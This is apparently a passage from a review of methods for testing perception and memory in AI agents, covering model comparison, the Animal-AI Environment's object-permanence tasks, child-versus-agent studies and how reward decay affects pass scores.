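Here δ is the age of the evidence and T is the time between dot changes. For evidence 20 ms old, the formula gives 0.8 if the dots change every 100 ms and 0 if they change every 10 ms. This version predicted people's answers slightly better than the original. The researchers then designed a stimulus that changes the image in only one eye, to distinguish between two other models that give identical predictions for standard patterns. In simulations, the two models' predictions differed by up to 7.1%.

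An equal number of parameters does not guarantee equal flexibility, because the same seven parameters can allow a more flexible fit with some inputs than with others. Similarly, matching the number of weights did not help Avitan and Golan recover the true model in their simulations.

### Animal experiments in a virtual arena

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-dimensional game for testing agents on experiments designed for animals. In a square arena 40 units wide, an agent collects rewards that stand for food and avoids harmful objects. The game's library includes 900 tasks on spatial reasoning, working memory, number and tool use, and more than 12,000 on object permanence, the ability to keep track of hidden objects. In one of these, the agent cannot move while a green ball drops behind a wall, and then has to go and find it.

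*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 agents, including the two best entries in the environment's first competition. Children and agents did about equally well on simple navigation. The agents did much worse when they had to take a detour or find hidden food, and both groups did badly at using tools. In 2025, Voudouris and colleagues tested newer agents, including Dreamer-v3, which learns to predict the results of its actions. They still described some of the experiments as too difficult for leading systems.

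*A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please* (2024) tested multimodal language models in the arena. They could do tasks of this kind without further training, but children did better. Current models are far more capable than those of 2024, so this comparison is out of date.

Scores in the arena also depend on the total reward that the experimenter counts as a pass, and the agent's reward can fall a little at every step. Suppose the food is worth 1, the time limit is 250 steps and the pass mark is 0.5. An agent that finds the food after 150 steps has lost 150/250, or 0.6, so it ends with 0.4 and fails, even if its memory is perfect. Experimenters can turn off this loss of reward, which would help to separate memory from speed.

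### Static tests and tests over time

In a static test, the experimenter chooses every image and can compare several readouts of the same activations. This makes static tests better for finding out what a representation contains, but they cannot measure search, memory or the decision to stop.

An agent's actions determine what it sees next, so two agents in the same arena may receive different images. An agent that turns away from the hiding place may fail because it never saw the food disappear. Exploration also affects training, because an agent that never reaches the food cannot learn from the reward. An experimenter could separate perception from the choice of where to look by recording one agent's views, showing them to both agents' networks and fitting the same kind of decoder to each.

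Control tasks can separate the effects of memory and movement on an agent's score. Suppose food is in one of two places, and an agent reaches it on 80% of trials when it is visible and 60% when the experimenter hides it. An agent that moved equally well but guessed the place would succeed on 40% of hidden trials, half of 80%. If hiding the food does not affect the agent's movement, the agent must have chosen the correct place on 0.6/0.8, or 75%, of hidden trials.
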